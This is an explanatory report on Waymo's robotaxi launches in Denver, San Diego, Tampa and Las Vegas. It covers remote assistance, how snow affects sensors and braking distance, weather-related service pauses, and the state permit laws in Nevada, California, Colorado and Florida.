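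Markey's office asked whether the worker lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture, but it had no evidence of either. The licence question is reasonable, since a driver from Manila might not know the unusual American rules for passing a stopped school bus. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules, tests their English and retrains all its remote staff every six months.

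In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD spent several days auditing one of Waymo's remote assistance sites. It confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide and that the staff were giving assistance, not driving remotely. Waymo (2025) published the result. Such an audit can establish that the training and procedures are sound, but a worker can follow them and still misread a scene.

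The safety researcher Philip Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks it matters whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together, not what these workers are called. This seems right, because wrong advice that leads a car past a school bus puts the children in the same danger whether the worker was "driving" or "advising". Markey has said he will propose legislation on where the staff can work, their qualifications, the permitted delay and what companies must report.

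### When the car cannot continue

Sometimes the car stays stopped even after good advice from remote staff, or its software determines that stopping is safest. The car is designed to pull over after a collision, whether or not a worker has confirmed the crash, and to find somewhere to stop if it loses its connection to remote staff. Engineers call this stopped state a "minimal risk condition".

A stopped car may be able to set off again by itself once the obstacle is gone. If it cannot, Waymo sends Roadside Assistance, a team of specialists who can drive the car. Waymo says on its help page for riders that the team will arrive within a few minutes and drive the passenger to their destination. If the car is too damaged to drive, the Event Response Team arranges a tow.

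Stopping lowers the risk that the car will hit someone, but it can block other traffic. The car is out of the way if it pulls into a parking bay, but on a narrow street with vehicles along both kerbs there may be nowhere to pull in. Waymo's remote staff cannot drive the car away, so the road may stay blocked until someone gets there in person.

That happened in Austin, where a Waymo was in the way during the emergency response to a shooting until a police officer got in and moved it, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Remote driving might have cleared the road sooner, but it would have brought back the delay that Waymo avoids by only giving advice. For now, the quickest way to move a stranded Waymo may be for a police officer or firefighter to drive it, which makes the training Waymo gives local emergency crews before a launch more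 important than it sounds.

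## Driving through Denver's winter

Denver is the first city with regular snow where Waymo carries the public. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* puts Denver's snowfall at about 56 inches a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city. The Colorado Sun gives 57 inches, and the 30-year normal at Denver's airport is 47. When public rides began in September, Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow.

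### What snow does to the sensors and the map

A lidar pulse that hits a snowflake bounces back early. In heavy snow, these reflections fill the point cloud with specks close to the car, and less light reaches objects behind the flakes. Software can delete the specks, but if it deletes too many points, it may also remove part of a thin object such as a bicycle. Snow affects radar less, so radar can still detect the bicycle.

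Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines, who studies how autonomous systems cope with harsh conditions, said in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* that snow, ice and slush stick to sensor housings and can "blind or degrade performance". Having three kinds of sensor helps less against this buildup than it does in the dark, because slush from one passing truck can hit all of them on that side of the car.

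Snow also hides the lane lines. The car then has to rely on its map and the vehicles around it, Zhu said. But the map shows the street without snow. After a plough passes, a bank of snow may fill half of the kerb lane, and drivers may have worn two tracks where the map has three lanes. A car that kept strictly to its mapped lane could end up in the snowbank or between two lines of traffic. Zhu added that uneven ploughing is especially hard for these systems because they have trouble with the subtle cues that people use, such as the edge of a kerb.

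The Denver Gazette (2025) quoted a commentator, Lahijanian, who wondered how the sensors would read snow-covered road signs and whether hail would damage the roof sensors. The map partly solves the sign problem, but it does not help with snow-covered temporary signs.

### Stopping on snow and ice

Better sensors cannot give the tyres more grip. The coefficient of friction, μ, is the greatest force the tyres can exert along the road divided by the weight they carry. A car of mass m braking as hard as it can therefore slows with a force of μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). It stops when that force has used up its kinetic energy, ½mv². Setting ½mv² equal to μmgd gives the braking distance:

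d = v² / (2μg)

Mass cancels out, so in this simple model a full van needs the same distance to stop as an empty one. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, v²/(2g) is about 9.2 metres, and dividing by the friction coefficient μ gives the stopping distance on each surface.

| Surface | μ | Braking distance from 30 mph | Speed still left after 13 m | Starting speed that allows a stop in 13 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
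| Dry road | 0.7 | 13 m | 0 | 30 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 46 m | 25 mph | 16 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 92 m | 28 mph | 11 mph |

The friction values are illustrative, since real grip varies with temperature, tyres and snow conditions. The calculation also assumes a level road and leaves out reaction time.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 13 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. If the car brakes at once, it stops just in time on a dry road, but on packed snow it is still doing about 25 mph when it reaches the pedestrian. To stop within 13 metres on the snow, it would have to be travelling at about 16 mph when it started braking.

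Quick reactions shorten stopping distance by a smaller proportion on ice than on a dry road. At 30 mph, each second of delay adds about 13 metres on any surface. If a computer braked a full second sooner than a person, it would stop in 13 metres instead of 26 on a dry road, and in 92 metres instead of 105 on ice. Most of the safety on ice has to come from slowing down beforehand, which has its own risk when the drivers behind are still doing 30.

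To choose a safe speed, the car has to estimate how much grip the road offers before it needs to brake. That is difficult with black ice, which Zhu called "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". The car can detect its wheels slipping only once it is already on the ice.

### Waymo's method for winter

On 27 October 2025, eight weeks after its first cars reached Denver, Waymo published *Creating an all-weather Driver*, which describes how it prepares for these conditions. Waymo wrote that its system already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and presented snow as something it was still working towards.

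| Part of the method | What Waymo describes |
|---|---|
| Driving in snow | "Tens of thousands of miles" in places including Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra |
| Recognizing the surface | Software that tells snow, slush, ice and normal road apart |
| Adjusting to grip | Changes to speed, acceleration and braking when the car detects less traction |
| Sharing conditions | Each car acts as a weather station for the rest of the fleet in its city |
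| Keeping the sensors clear | Automatic cleaning, with heating elements |
| Closed courses | Extreme situations, such as losing traction on ice |
| Simulation | Rare events, such as the previous winter's snow in New Orleans |
| Deciding when to run | Guidelines based on local conditions |

Waymo gave a figure only for its snow mileage, which it put at tens of thousands of miles. It did not separate the miles its software drove from those a person drove. It also cited more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall, over a thousand times as many. Tens of thousands of miles can supply many images of slush for training, but they are too few to establish a crash rate, because human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes that injure someone.

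The case that the car is safe in snow therefore depends heavily on closed-course tests and simulation. Waymo called the car's responses to low grip "consistent and thoroughly tested" but published no test results. It could have reported how often the software mistakes ice for wet road, or the car's stopping distance on each surface. Waymo also needs such measurements to calibrate the simulator, because a simulated car with too much grip can stop in time when a real one would not.

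Sharing reports of road conditions between cars could give Waymo an advantage over human drivers, who usually don't know a junction is icy until they reach it. If one Ojai slips there, the next can approach more slowly. But Waymo has only dozens of cars in Denver at launch, so on many streets no other Waymo will have passed recently. Ice can also form or melt before the next car arrives.

The hardware changes are easier to match to the problems. Besides the redesigned lidar, the sixth-generation system has new radar software for tracking objects in rain and snow, according to Westword. The cleaning system is meant to work without the car having to pull over. Waymo also has not quantified how well any of this copes with hours of slush.

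### The mild winter before the launch

Waymo's cars spent only one winter in Denver before the specialists left, and it was a poor one for practising on snow. In March 2026, Westword called it the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century. After Waymo announced driverless operation in July, some Westword readers objected for that reason. Mitchell (2026) collected their reactions in *Denver commuters remain split on Waymo*, under the headline that Waymo "didn't get a real winter to test drive".

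The winter of 2025–26 was Colorado's warmest since records began in 1895, and the state's snowpack was the lowest on record, according to the Colorado Climate Center's *Water Year 2026 In Review* (2026). December was 8.9°F above the 1991–2020 normal, and February was 7.6°F above.

The "driest" claim is harder to confirm. Across Colorado, December and January each ranked 34th driest in 131 years, and February ranked 37th, so about a quarter of years were drier in each of those months. These figures are statewide, and the snowpack mostly reflects conditions in the mountains, so Denver may have been drier. Warm weather alone can spoil winter testing by turning snow to rain or melting it off the roads within hours.

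The Ojai had driven in Denver even less than the Jaguars, which had done the mapping since September. It was still new to the city when Westword wrote about it in early March. That March was Colorado's warmest on record, at 9.8°F above normal, and its third driest, so the van that now carries Denver's passengers can have driven in very little snow there before the launch.

On 3 March, Waymo released videos of its vehicles driving in snow in Denver and five other cities, including Detroit and New York. The videos are evidence that the cars drove in snow, but Waymo chose the clips, and they can't show how often a specialist had to take over.

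Waymo responds that its Denver cars can benefit from winter driving elsewhere. "What one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet," spokesperson Sandy Karp told Westword, citing snowstorms in Minneapolis, record cold in Florida, lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain across the Northeast.

This is a good answer for the driving itself, because ice is as slippery in Minneapolis as in Denver and slush looks much the same on a camera in either city. Florida's cold is less relevant, since a dry road at 25°F still has plenty of grip. The answer's strength depends on how much snow the cars drove through elsewhere that winter, and Karp gave Westword no mileage.

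It is a weaker answer for the parts of a winter service that depend on the city. Karp said Waymo was still working out where to pick people up and drop them off around snowbanks, how to schedule charging in freezing temperatures, and how to fit in with local road maintenance and closures. Staff can plan for these, but they need real snow on Denver's streets to find out whether the plans work. Some mistakes would only make a ride late, but others could be dangerous, such as stopping in a traffic lane because a snowbank covers the kerb and having the passenger get out there.

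Waymo launched in Denver without waiting for a second winter. Its Safety Board could have judged the Ojai ready for snow, or it could have cleared the vans on the understanding that they would stay parked in a storm. Waymo has not disclosed the terms of the clearance.

### The first winter with passengers

Snow was late again after the public launch on 1 September. Denver's first accumulating snow comes around 19 October on average, but *Two West Waves Bring Heavy Snow to the Mountains* (Lockley, 2026) reported that the city was still waiting on 2 December. A few flakes fell on 21 November, but less than the 0.1 inches that count as measurable, according to *Denver Nears Record for Latest First Measurable Snow as Winter Stays Away* (Focal News, 2026). The latest first snowfall on record was on 10 December 2021.

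Waymo's cars had no snow to drive on in Denver during their first three months with public riders, so a clean record over that period would be no evidence that they can drive safely in snow.

More snow fell on the afternoon of 2 December. Rhodes (2026), in *Snowstorm Weather Forecast In Colorado*, calls it the season's first, but some had already fallen in November. It is unclear whether a measurable amount settled; Lockley had expected the warm ground to limit accumulation in the city.

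The first serious test was due on the evening of Saturday 5 December. Tornado Titans' *Big Weekend Snow Likely for Front Range/High Plains*, a forecast from the day before, calls the storm the region's first widespread significant snowfall of the season. Focal News' *Winter Storm Watch Issued for Denver Metro and Eastern Plains* (2026) predicts 3 to 6 inches for Denver, while Rhodes's article predicts 5 to 8 inches by the end of the weekend. Forecasters expected snow to start settling in the city at about 6 p.m. and to stick to the roads overnight. It is not yet known whether Waymo will keep its cars running, restrict them or pause the service.

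The timing is awkward for a taxi service because the Parade of Lights was to fill downtown on Saturday evening and the Broncos had a home game on Sunday afternoon at Empower Field, inside Waymo's service area. The roads could also stay difficult after the snow stops, so Waymo will have to decide when to resume service as well as when to stop it. Focal News forecast highs just above freezing and lows of 15°F from Sunday to Tuesday, so slush could melt by day and freeze into ice at night.

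### When Waymo suspends rides

In October 2025, Waymo promised "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate", but it gave no snow depth, visibility or temperature at which it would stop. Karp told Westword only that the company watches conditions in real time and adjusts. The best guide to what it might do in Denver is how it has handled storms elsewhere, although these pauses were mainly about rain, wind and flooding:

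- On Christmas Day 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service. The notice in the app cited a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service, according to Small (2025), in *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*.
- In May 2026, Waymo suspended service in Dallas, Austin, Houston and San Antonio. Its spokesperson pointed to severe storms across the South, as reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*.
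- On 23 November 2026, Waymo paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area from 4 a.m. because of storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

Waymo seems willing to suspend service across a whole city because of a forecast or an official warning, before its cars get into trouble. It is unclear whether it will do the same in Denver's first storm. The winter storm watch of 4 December covered the southern and southeastern suburbs and part of the northeastern plains, while Waymo's zone extends only as far south as the University of Denver.

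According to TNW, a single car can also stop by itself when conditions worsen, which Waymo compared to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. This works better in a cloudburst that may pass in minutes than in snow that falls all night. A car stopped on a street narrowed by snowbanks could block the plough, and staff would have to drive through the same snow to move it. Pausing the service before the storm avoids both problems.

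According to TNW, regulators in the European Union must approve weather limits as part of a car's operational design domain, and the car must carry out a prescribed safety manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of that domain. Waymo will have to meet these rules in Munich, where it wants to start a service in late 2027.

Frequent pauses would make the Denver service safer but less useful. Waymo argued in its October post that people need reliable transport most in winter, and those who cannot get a Waymo may ride with a human driver on the same ice. Pauses would also complicate comparisons of crash rates. If Waymo parks its fleet in every serious snowfall, its Denver record will cover only the easier days, so a fair comparison would have to leave out the human crashes that happened while its cars were parked.

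## Permits in Nevada and California

Waymo's Safety Board decides when a car is ready to drive without a specialist, but the company also needs government permission to run a service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes and lights and oversees recalls. Each state decides who or what may drive on its roads and which companies may carry paying passengers.

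Amazon's Zoox also needed a federal exemption because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and so falls outside several federal standards. Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026, after NHTSA had granted it a two-year exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles nationwide (Gioino, 2026, *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*). Waymo did not need such an exemption because the Ojai has a steering wheel and pedals.

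Nevada will not register an autonomous vehicle that lacks a label certifying that it meets federal safety standards, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network, a guide to transport rules for businesses. The label applies to the van and is not evidence of how well the Waymo Driver drives it. In both Nevada and California, two agencies have a role in approving paid driverless rides, one for the driving and one for the passengers.

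### Nevada's certificate for the cars

Much of Nevada's regulatory system comes from *AB69*, a 2017 state bill that changed the rules for autonomous driving and created separate rules for companies that sell driverless rides. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the driving under chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes. Waymo had to complete a "self-certification" and obtain a certificate of compliance from the DMV, according to the local guide Secret Las Vegas.

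*NRS 482A.080*, as published by Public.Law, requires a car with nobody at the wheel to be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if its driving system fails. The car must also be able to obey Nevada's traffic laws.

Under Justia's *NRS 482A.100* (2020), Nevada's DMV may require the manufacturer to certify that a vehicle complies with chapter 482A, but it may not use regulations to add requirements for operating or testing the vehicle. It therefore seems unable to set a maximum crash rate, for example.

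According to the Nevada DMV, the certificate covers particular makes, models and years, and a company that installs its system in another model must submit another set of documents. Waymo would therefore have to file again to add the Hyundai IONIQ 5 to its Las Vegas fleet, even though the car uses the same generation of the Waymo Driver as the Ojai.

### The taxi companies' objection

The DMV's certificate does not allow Waymo to sell rides. Chapter 706B requires a permit for that from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which calls such a business an "autonomous vehicle network company". Waymo applied on 8 June 2026, and the Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) gave the public until 16 July to protest.

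On the last day, Nevada Yellow Cab and several related companies asked to become parties to the case. Together they run more than 1,000 taxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) reproduces their petition, Waymo's response and the ruling.

The taxi companies complained mainly about competition. Nevada currently limits the county to about 3,530 taxis, while Waymo and Tesla were together asking for 6,000 robotaxis. The petition also cited Waymo cars that got stuck in San Francisco's 4 July crowds, the company's recall over cars that had entered closed highway work zones, and a federal demand for information about emergency scenes.

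The companies also objected to the secrecy. They had requested Waymo's application on 30 June and received a heavily redacted copy on 14 July, two days before the deadline. Waymo wanted to keep its intended operating area confidential, among other information, so the companies were arguing about a service without knowing which streets it would use.

Waymo replied that the taxi operators had filed the wrong kind of document and that running taxis gave them no expertise in automated driving. Its strongest point was that the law forbids the Authority to apply taxi and other motor-carrier rules to robotaxi companies. Waymo also said it was not in "the same on-demand taxi market", which is hard to accept, since someone leaving a casino on the Strip could take either a taxi or a robotaxi. The rules do protect taxis a little, because a robotaxi waiting for work generally can't park within 50 feet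 of a taxi stand and its operator may not solicit passengers.

Vaughn Hartung, the Authority's chairman, denied the petition on 28 July without a hearing. He agreed that the limits on taxis did not apply. He also ruled that an applicant's "historical safety performance" is not a criterion for a first permit. If the application is complete and the company meets the listed requirements, the Authority must issue the permit within 30 days. Hartung read the unredacted application in private and upheld all of Waymo's redactions.

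Filing the wrong document probably made little difference. When Aviari, a subsidiary of Uber, applied for its own permit, the same taxi companies filed a formal protest as well as a petition, and the presiding officer rejected both.

The ruling on safety matters more than the one on competition. Nevada's DMV relies on the company's own certification, and the Transportation Authority does not consider the driving record before issuing a first permit. Waymo's two approvals are therefore not an official finding that its cars crash less than human drivers. The Authority can suspend or revoke the permit, but only after a problem arises. The taxi companies had a commercial motive for asking how Waymo's cars would handle a holiday crowd in Las Vegas, but the question was a good one, and neither agency seems to have been responsible for answering it.

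### The decision of 20 August

The Nevada Transportation Authority's commissioners unanimously approved the applications from Waymo, Tesla and Aviari on 20 August, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). The approvals cover only Clark County. In the 12 months after receiving their permits, Waymo and Aviari may each run up to 1,000 vehicles, and Tesla up to 5,000.

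The Authority gave each company the cap it had requested, so a higher cap doesn't mean the Authority considers that company safer. Tesla's cap of 5,000 is especially surprising because its interim permit had allowed only ten cars, with human supervision, on an approved corridor along the Strip. The day before the decision, Gioino suggested that the Authority was using Zoox, whose cap had risen from 65 vehicles to 100, as a template for expanding new permits gradually. Tesla's increase doesn't fit that pattern. Waymo started with a few dozen cars, so its cap didn't restrict the launch.

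The other conditions affect the service more directly.

| Subject | What Waymo has to do |
|---|---|
| Inspections | Provide an inspection report and a sworn statement for each vehicle |
| Insurance | Maintain the required cover |
| Fares | File its rates before offering rides |
| The app | Tell the Authority when the app is finished, so that staff can check it before paid service starts |
| Passengers | Follow the rules on accessibility, discrimination and receipts |
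| Crashes | Report them to the Authority |
| Emergencies | Give local first responders a contact they can reach 24 hours a day |
| Airport | Get separate authorization from the Clark County Department of Aviation |
| Changes | Get approval before altering the operational design domain, the geofence (the electronic boundary of the service) or other operating limits |
| Starting date | Begin service within 120 days of receiving the permit |

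Waymo must file its fares, but the draft order for the meeting does not mention the Authority approving them. Taxi fares in the county, by contrast, are fixed by regulation, which was another of the taxi companies' complaints.

The public may not see much of what Waymo reports about crashes. The Nevada Legislature's list of provisions (2026) includes confidentiality for records in the same section as crash reporting. That section also requires the Authority to report to the legislature every year on the crashes and on whether insurance limits are high enough.

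Waymo plans to serve more of the region than its current Las Vegas zone covers. If the Authority approved only that zone, Waymo needs its consent for any expansion, but if the original approval covered a larger area, Waymo can expand within it. Outsiders can't easily find out which area the Authority approved because Waymo treated its operating area as confidential.

The state's announcement and the draft order describe the 120-day deadline differently. Under the announcement, Waymo had to start the service within 120 days of the permit. Under the draft order, it had to meet the conditions for receiving the permit within 120 days of the order. Waymo carried its first public riders 25 days after the vote, so it met the deadline under either version.

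The announcement also quoted Kristopher Sanchez, who directs the state's business department, as supporting the Authority's commitment to review its rules as the companies grow. The Authority could then consider whether a first permit should depend on an applicant's safety record. Under Hartung's reading, adding that condition would require changing the statute or the regulations.

### Why Las Vegas opened after the other cities

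The permit is the most likely reason Las Vegas opened about two weeks after Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The Authority voted only 12 days before the other launches, and to receive the permit Waymo still had to submit documents for every vehicle, file its fares and have its app ready for review. Offering free rides probably would not have avoided the wait, since Zoox held a Nevada permit even when it was not charging.

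The Authority approved the application 73 days after Waymo filed it, which was not especially long given that the period for protests took up a month. Waymo had waited seven months after announcing its Las Vegas plans before it applied. It may have wanted to finish more testing first, or it may have expected a quick approval. Waymo has not publicly blamed the permit for the later opening, so other preparations in the city could also have delayed it.

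### What Clark County controls

Clark County's government had no vote in these decisions. A county spokesperson told Gioino that the county "does not authorize this type of transportation" but is "directly impacted" by it, and named the fire department, business licensing and the airport among the services affected.

The county also can't make Waymo pay for those effects through a special charge. Counsel Stack's *Nev. Rev. Stat. § 706B.290* (2026) shows that state law, with some exceptions, prohibits local governments from imposing taxes or fees on a permitted robotaxi company or its cars. AB69 also bans local requirements for automated driving systems. If a stopped robotaxi delays a fire engine, the county can complain to the state, but it can't write its own rules for where the cars may drive.

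Airports are the main exception because Public.Law's *NRS 706B.290* allows them to require a robotaxi company to obtain a separate permit, pay a fee and follow other conditions. So although the state included Harry Reid International Airport in Waymo's approved area in August, Waymo still had to negotiate with the county. When the airport rides began in October, Waymo published a welcoming statement from James Chrisley, the county's director of aviation.

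### California's two permits

California also requires separate permits for driving and passenger service, and a company needs both to charge for driverless rides. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the deployment permit, which a company needs to move from testing its driverless cars to offering them for public use. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private passenger carriers, issues the permit to carry passengers.

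Waymo already had a paid service in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it had to extend its existing permissions to San Diego. In early November 2025, the local blog SanDiegoVille (2025) reported that the Commission still had to approve an expansion before commercial rides could begin. Later that month, the DMV enlarged Waymo's approved driving area to cover much of Southern California, including San Diego.

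It is less clear when the Commission's permission first covered San Diego, but it must have done so by the first public rides. The Commission approved the Ojai only 18 days before those rides, so California's process may have nearly delayed the San Diego launch too.

Waymo began supervised driving well before most of these approvals. According to SanDiegoVille, it started testing in San Diego with people behind the wheel in early 2025, months before it announced a service there. Residents had seen the cars in Little Italy, Hillcrest, East Village, Mission Hills and Balboa Park.

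### Traffic violations without a driver

San Diego's service started under new state rules. California's DMV announced the rules' approval on 28 April 2026, with some taking effect immediately and others later, according to CDLLife (2026), a trucking news site. Many of the rules implement AB 1777, a 2024 state law.

Police normally give traffic tickets to the driver. Since 1 July, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the company when a car has no driver, as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains. If a Waymo makes an illegal turn in San Diego, an officer can now record the violation.

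The company then has to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 in some cases. If it doesn't, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026). These reports let the agency spot a mistake that a fleet keeps making, even if each officer sees it only once.

These notices work mainly as reports to the regulator, though many headlines called them "citations". The safety researcher Philip Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that there was some validity to the argument that "just keeping score" could be enough. For Koopman, what matters is what happens next. That seems right, because losing permission to operate in California would hurt Waymo far more than any traffic fine, but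 the threat works only if the DMV is willing to act on the notices it receives.

### Clearing cars from an emergency

The new rules also cover robotaxis that block emergency crews. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can send an electronic message that closes an area to the cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Nevada requires companies to have a 24-hour contact, but the state's announcement gives no time limit for answering calls.

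After an official sends such a message, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, as California Insider reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Cars that violate the restriction can put the company's permit at risk.

Some commenters objected that the draft of this rule went further than AB 1777 allowed. The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it had changed the definition of an "avoidance area" to match the law before adopting the rule. The company must direct its cars to stay away for the period the official sets, including any extension.

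The two minutes seem to apply to the company's instruction to its cars, so the cars may take longer to leave. An electronic boundary should work well for a Waymo several streets away, because the car can plan another route. It is less useful for one stopped between two fire engines that can't find a way through. Someone may have to drive that car out, as a police officer did in Austin.

### San Diego's part in the launch

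Mayor Todd Gloria backed Waymo's plans from the start. SanDiegoVille quoted him as saying the city was exploring how such services could make transport "more accessible, more sustainable, and more connected". In a Waymo post when the service opened to everyone in October, Bob Kelly, founder of the San Diego Seniors Community Foundation, called transport a lifeline for older people's independence. Waymo naturally chose supporters for its post, so Kelly's endorsement is little guide to what the rest of the city thought.

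The mayor's support helped Waymo politically but was not legally required. State agencies issue both permits, so a mayor who opposed the launch could have lobbied against it but could not have refused permission. Expansions do not need a city permit either, including the extension of the San Diego zone north to La Jolla that Waymo announced at the end of October.

San Diego's powers cover particular incidents. Its police can report a Waymo that breaks a traffic law, but the DMV decides whether to restrict the permit. If a wildfire closes a road, local officials can order the fleet to stay out of the emergency zone without first asking either state agency, but only for as long as the emergency lasts.

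## State law in Colorado and Florida

Nevada and California both required paperwork before Waymo's cars could carry the public with nobody at the wheel. Colorado and Florida have no such requirement for a driving system that can obey the law. They also bar cities from making their own rules for driverless cars. The two states differ on who counts as the driver, which matters when police issue a traffic ticket.

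### Colorado's test for a driving system

Colorado's law began as the state's first bill on self-driving cars, which passed in 2017 with support from both parties, according to CPR News' *Lawmakers Put ‘Light Touch’ On Regulations* (2017). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 17-213* (2017) covers systems at levels 4 and 5, and lets anyone use one that is "capable of complying with every state and federal law" that applies to what it is doing. Rules for human drivers, such as the need for a licence, do not apply to a system like Waymo's, but rules about the physical driving, such as stopping at a red light, do.

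In Colorado, anyone testing a driving system that cannot obey every law must first get approval from the State Patrol and the state's Department of Transportation. Testing without approval is a traffic infraction, and a State Patrol officer may impound the car until the tester gets approval or swears to stop testing.

The French company EasyMile launched driverless shuttles in 2021 in Golden, west of Denver. A three-member state task force supported the launch, according to Government Technology's *As Waymo Rolls in Denver, Colorado Lacks Oversight Agency*, a reprinted Denver Post story from late 2025. The shuttles rarely went faster than 10 mph, stalled at roundabouts and had several collisions. Golden ended the service after less than a year.

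Waymo did not need that approval if its system can obey the law. The statute does not require any agency to check whether it can, so in practice Waymo makes that judgment itself. Shoshana Lew, director of the state's Department of Transportation, acknowledged to the Denver Post that the task force only gives advice. Her department must report to legislators on the testing of these systems by 1 September each year, which in 2026 was the day Waymo's public rides began in Denver.

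The law also bars state agencies and local governments from setting different standards for a driving system than for a human driver. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB17-213* (2017) would not have let local authorities "burden, regulate, or prohibit" the use of these systems at all. The final wording lets Denver hold a Waymo to any driving rule that it applies to human drivers.

### The permit to charge fares

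Colorado requires permission to sell rides, separate from permission to drive. The state's Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger transport, including Uber and Lyft, and lawmakers renewed it in 2026 for another seven years, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Transportation and Motor Vehicles Summary of Major Legislation* (2026). The commission's *Transportation Rules* define compensation as anything of value that a carrier receives, directly or indirectly, which clearly includes Waymo's fares.

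It is less clear which permit Waymo needs. One candidate is the large-market taxicab permit, which the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Passenger Carrier FAQs* says is for companies that carry anyone on demand in Denver and nearby counties. It requires at least 25 vehicles in that area. Waymo had a couple of dozen in Denver in August, according to The Colorado Sun. Waymo also resembles Uber and Lyft, which come under separate rules for "transportation network companies", but they connect riders with drivers and Waymo's cars have none.

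The best available account of the terms is Hoodline's *Snow Or No, Waymo Robotaxis Set To Invade Denver Streets* (2026), an AI-assisted article from March that draws on the Denver Post. It reports that the Commission planned to license Waymo, require insurance and set other safety conditions. Waymo would have 30 days to report any crash that injured someone or caused more than $5,000 in property damage. Megan Castle, a Commission spokeswoman, said the Commission would step in once Waymo started carrying passengers. So Waymo very probably needed a permit to charge fares, but it is unclear what kind it received, when it did so or whether the final terms match the plan.

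Hoodline also wrote that state and local officials would not approve full commercial service until they had seen the cars handle ice and snow. This is hard to believe, since Denver's transport department told CBS News it has no regulatory role in how the cars drive, and the public was riding before any snow fell. A state snow test for robotaxis alone would probably also break the 2017 ban on separate standards, since human taxi drivers don't have to pass one. The Commission is less likely to break the ban by requiring insurance and crash reports, because those are conditions on the business and do not affect how the car drives.

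### Attempts to tighten Colorado's law

Colorado's legislators have mostly worried about trucks. In 2025, Representative Sheila Lieder introduced a bill to require every automated commercial vehicle to carry someone with a commercial driving licence, who would watch the driving and be ready to intervene. The fine would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence, according to CDLLife's *Colorado bill to require a human driver with a CDL*.

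Lieder argued that the technology was not ready for Colorado's roads. According to Kiowa County Press' *Rep. Lieder*, the truck developer Kodiak Robotics responded that the country already has more than 400,000 truck accidents a year. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it.

Lieder tried again in 2026 with House Bill 26-1286, which required a person in the driver's seat and kept the same fines. A later version would have expired in September 2031, after the State Patrol reported on its effects, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The Reason Foundation objected in *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* that no state had enacted such a ban, while three dozen had explicitly authorized testing or deployment. The bill's last recorded action was on 21 May, according to Bill Sponsor (2026), and it is unclear whether it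 became law. Either way, it would have little effect on Waymo's passengers, because the bill as introduced exempts light-duty vehicles, which should include the Ojai.

Doerfler (2026) reported on 4 December 2026, in *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*, that Colorado legislators were looking at how to ticket a robotaxi without a driver and what help disabled riders may need to board one. Any bill would have to wait for the 2027 session.

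### Florida's 2019 law

Florida first passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012. A later law, which the governor signed on 13 June 2019, made Waymo's Tampa service possible, according to BillTrack50 (2019). The main rules, in the Florida Senate's *316.85 Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), allow a fully autonomous vehicle to operate with or without a human operator aboard and do not require a licensed one. The Florida Senate's *322.015 Exemption* (2025) exempts a car driving itself with no human operator from the state's chapter on driving licences.

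Florida's traffic code also treats the driving system as the vehicle's operator when the system is on, even if there is a person in the car, so neither a passenger nor a Waymo employee in the back seat of a Tampa Waymo is its operator. Colorado law does not settle who the operator is in that situation.

Florida's 2019 law has a separate rule for remotely operated cars. The remote operator must be in the United States and hold a US driving licence, according to a Florida Senate summary. Waymo insists that its remote staff only advise the car. That distinction matters more in Florida because it could determine whether staff in the Philippines may do the job.

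Waymo doesn't need a special robotaxi permit in Florida, as it does in Nevada. Florida applies its ride-hailing law to driverless networks, except for provisions that make sense only for a human driver. It also requires insurance under a separate section, 627.749.

Florida's ban on local rules goes further than Colorado's. Florida cities and counties cannot tax autonomous vehicles or their operators, charge them fees, or subject them to taxi rules or any other requirement of their own. Denver may hold a Waymo to the same driving standards as a human, but Tampa could not make Waymo follow a local taxi rule even if every human taxi driver had to. Florida airports and seaports, however, can charge reasonable fees, in line with what similar services pay, and choose where the cars wait and pick people up.

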